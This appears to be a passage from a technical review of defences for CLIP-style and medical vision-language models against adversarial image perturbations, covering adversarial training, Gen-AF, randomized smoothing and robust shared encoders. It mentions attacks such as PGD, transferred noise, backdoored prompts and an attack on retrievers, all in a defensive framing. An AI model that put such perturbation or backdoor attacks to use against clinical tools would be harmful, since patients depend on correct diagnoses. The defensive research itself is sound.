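*Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how quickly the drawbacks of adversarial training grow with the size of the noise. Earlier methods for CLIP train the encoder to keep an attacked image close to the text for its own class, such as "wolf". Dong and colleagues also use broader classes, such as "canine" and "mammal", and train the model on a single perturbation that attacks the specific and broad classes together.

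The researchers fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and averaged its zero-shot accuracy over 15 image datasets. They used the same perturbation budget in training and testing, except for ordinary CLIP, which had no adversarial training.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP, attacked at 1/255 | 64.9% | 7.2% |
| Defended at 1/255 | 62.1% | 44.3% |
| Defended at 2/255 | 52.3% | 31.6% |
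| Defended at 3/255 | 44.3% | 24.6% |
| Defended at 4/255 | 38.8% | 19.0% |

At a perturbation limit of 1/255, the defence lowers accuracy on clean images by less than three points and helps a lot against attacks. At 4/255, it lowers clean accuracy by 26 points, and the model is still wrong on four out of five attacked images. The main transfer attacks on medical models use larger perturbations, between 8/255 and 20/255.

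White-box attacks are a hard test, though. The model defended at 1/255 kept an average accuracy of about 58% against two black-box attacks, so defending against an attacker without the weights may require a smaller trade-off.

Dong and colleagues also defended a CLIP model for chest X-rays and tested it against attacks at 1/255 on three collections. Under attack, their best version's AUC fell from 0.876 to 0.724 on CheXpert, from 0.730 to 0.571 on ChestX-ray14 and from 0.639 to 0.562 on PadChest. The last two attacked scores are close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. They compared the model only with other defended models, so we can't work out how much the defence raised AUC under attack or lowered it on unattacked images.

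The results on PCam, one of the 15 collections, show why clean accuracy matters. The task is to say whether a lymph node patch contains a tumour, and a program that gave the same answer for every patch would be right about half the time, with or without an attack. On clean patches, ordinary CLIP was right 52% of the time and the defended model 51%. The defence raised accuracy under attack from 0.08% to about 36%, which is still lower than that program would score.

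### Protecting a model built on a public encoder

A hospital that builds on a public encoder may not have the resources to retrain it from scratch. Zhou and colleagues tested defences that need fewer resources, again using the traffic sign classifier. They first applied adversarial training to the head alone and left the encoder frozen. The attacks still succeeded more than half the time on average, because the classifier relied mostly on the encoder and the attacker had an exact copy of it. Distilling the encoder into a new one gave a similar result. Deleting weights had little effect on the attacks until at least 60% of the weights were gone, and by then accuracy on clean images had fallen by nearly 30%.

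Adversarial training of the whole model helped more but damaged the features that made the encoder useful. Their own method, Gen-AF, tries to limit this damage:

1. The developer trains the encoder and head on attacked images, but changes the encoder much more slowly than the head. An extra term in the loss keeps the distances between attacked images similar to those between clean ones.
2. The developer disturbs the weights of one layer at a time and measures how much the loss on attacked images rises. A large rise means that the model's robustness depends on that layer.
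3. The developer freezes the layers that matter most for robustness and trains the others on clean images to recover accuracy.

Zhou and colleagues tested Gen-AF on ten encoders and six datasets of everyday images, using noise made on the public encoder, which is the fine-tuned-descendant case. With encoders pretrained on CIFAR10, average accuracy under the AdvEncoder attack ranged from 65% to 87%. Averages were similar under the PAP attack, but one classifier's accuracy was only 14%.

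The Gen-AF paper also reports high accuracy on clean images, but some of the figures are hard to reconcile with those for undefended models. With one encoder and 20 ImageNet classes, the undefended classifier was right on 60.6% of clean images, while the Gen-AF version was right on 82.0% of attacked ones. A defence shouldn't improve ordinary classification that much, so the two versions may have differed in other ways, such as training time.

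Gen-AF also simplifies adversarial training. According to its pseudocode, the developer makes the attacked images once, at the start, and doesn't update them as the weights change. This may be enough against an attacker who has only the public encoder, but someone who obtained the finished model could look for new weaknesses.

The same concern applies to Wang and colleagues' proposal to train more robust pathology encoders on their universal noise patterns. Training on stored patterns would take little compute, and Gen-AF's results suggest that it could help against noise made on the old encoder. But an attacker can make a new pattern in about 13 minutes. If the developers released the retrained encoder, they would need to show that it also resists patterns made on its new weights.

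### Repairs and guarantees

Backdoored prompts are a more contained problem. Khan and colleagues propose a way to repair them, but a hospital that distrusts a downloaded prompt could discard it and train its own.

None of the defences so far guarantees that an attack will fail. Randomized smoothing can, within limits. The system makes many copies of an image $x$, adds different random noise $\eta$ to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common answer:

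$$\hat y = \arg\max_{c}\ P_{\eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\,\sigma^2 I)}\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the typical size of the noise. If the most common answer has probability $p_A$ and the second most common has $p_B$, no perturbation of total length less than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can change the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. $R$ is the certified radius. It holds for any attack, including noise transferred from a surrogate that the hospital has never heard of.

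The certified radius is usually small compared with the perturbations used in the medical studies. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, $\sigma$ is 0.25, and the model gives one answer on 90% of the noisy copies and another on 10%. The radius is then $0.25 \times 1.28 = 0.32$. The guarantee covers perturbations up to this length, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values. Changing every value in a 448-by-448 colour image by 8/255 gives a length of about 24.3, or 76 times the certified radius. A perturbation of length 0.32 spread evenly over the image would change each value by about a tenth of one grey level.

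Stronger noise would increase the radius but hide the scan. Even if the model gave the same answer on 99.9% of the noisy copies, a radius of 24.3 would need a $\sigma$ of nearly 8, where 1 is the difference between black and white.

Smoothing also takes a lot of computing, because the system has to estimate $p_A$ from repeated runs. If all of 100 runs agree, we can be 99.9% confident that $p_A$ is above 0.933, which gives a guaranteed radius of $1.5\sigma$. If all of 10,000 runs agree, the radius rises to $3.2\sigma$, so a hundred times as much computing only about doubles it.

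Pramana and colleagues include smoothing in SafeMed-R1 and describe how to calculate the radius, but they report no certified accuracy. They say the method still requires too much computation to scale to realistic medical workloads. Smoothing also requires a model that classifies noisy images well, which normally means retraining it. PromptSmooth (2024) avoids retraining by learning a text prompt that helps a frozen medical vision-language model classify noisy images. Both approaches certify a choice from a list of answers. A full radiology report is harder to certify, because each noisy copy of an image might produce a different report.

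### One fix for every task

If a shared encoder can spread a weakness to many clinical tools, it may also be able to spread a fix. Suppose a more robust encoder $E$ never lets an attack move an image's embedding by more than a distance $r$. The score of any linear head with weights $w$ can then change by at most

$$\big|\,w\cdot\big(E(x+\delta)-E(x)\big)\big| \ \le\ \|w\|\, r.$$

This holds for every linear head, including those not yet trained. Some tasks would still benefit more than others. If $r = 0.2$ and the weights have length 2, an attack can shift the score by at most 0.4. It therefore can't change the decision for a patient whose clean score is 0.6 from the threshold, but it may if the score is only 0.3 away. Adversarial training should make large movements harder to find, but it doesn't prove that such a limit holds.

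Experiments on photographs support the argument. *Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) replaced LLaVA's usual CLIP encoder with ViT-G, a large encoder adversarially trained on a huge collection of web images, then trained the connecting layer and language model on ordinary images. The paper compared this model with one using FARE, a robust version of CLIP whose embeddings stay close enough to the original's that it can replace CLIP without retraining the language model. The table gives caption scores (CIDEr) on COCO photographs and the percentage of correct answers about text in images, before and after a white-box attack at 4/255.

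| Encoder | Captions: clean | Captions: attacked | Text questions: clean | Text questions: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 126.5 | 3.6 | 44.1 | 0 |
| FARE | 117.3 | 35.1 | 33.4 | 9.7 |
| Robust ViT-G | 110.4 | 76.6 | 24.3 | 14.5 |

The language model had no adversarial training, so the protection came from the encoder. Dong and colleagues found something similar with BLIP. When they replaced only its image encoder with a robust one, it scored 58.9 on captioning under a 1/255 attack, compared with 62.5 when they adversarially fine-tuned BLIP itself.

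The tasks share both the protection and the loss of performance, but not equally. With the robust ViT-G, the caption score on clean images fell by 13%, while accuracy on questions about text fell by 45%. Some of these drops may come from other differences between the encoders, since ViT-G learned to classify images. Reading small print and finding a small nodule both depend on fine detail, so an encoder that is good enough for recognising the type of scan might be too inaccurate for some diagnoses.

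A robust encoder also gives little protection if an ordinary one is used alongside it. When Malik and colleagues gave LLaVA both the robust ViT-G and ordinary CLIP, its clean caption score returned to 125.9, but its score under a somewhat weaker attack at 4/255 fell from 93.2 to 18.1. Medical retrieval systems often have one encoder for finding reports and another inside the VLM. Making only the VLM's encoder robust would leave the retriever open to an attack like Medusa.

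There is much less medical evidence for a shared fix. Dong and colleagues' chest X-ray model used one defended encoder on three collections, but they did not compare it with an undefended model. In pathology, fine-tuning encoders against stain and scanner differences made them more robust on many datasets but not all. SafeMed-R1 is less relevant because its training seems to have changed only small additions to the language model, so it would not help other tools that use the same image encoder.

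Even a good fix wouldn't reach existing products automatically. New weights usually change the embeddings, so developers would have to refit their models' heads and validate their tools again. Those who had fine-tuned the old encoder would also have to fine-tune the new one, and might lose some of its added robustness if they trained only on clean images. For example, each of the many models derived from MedGemma would remain exposed to adversarial noise made using the old public weights until its developers updated it.
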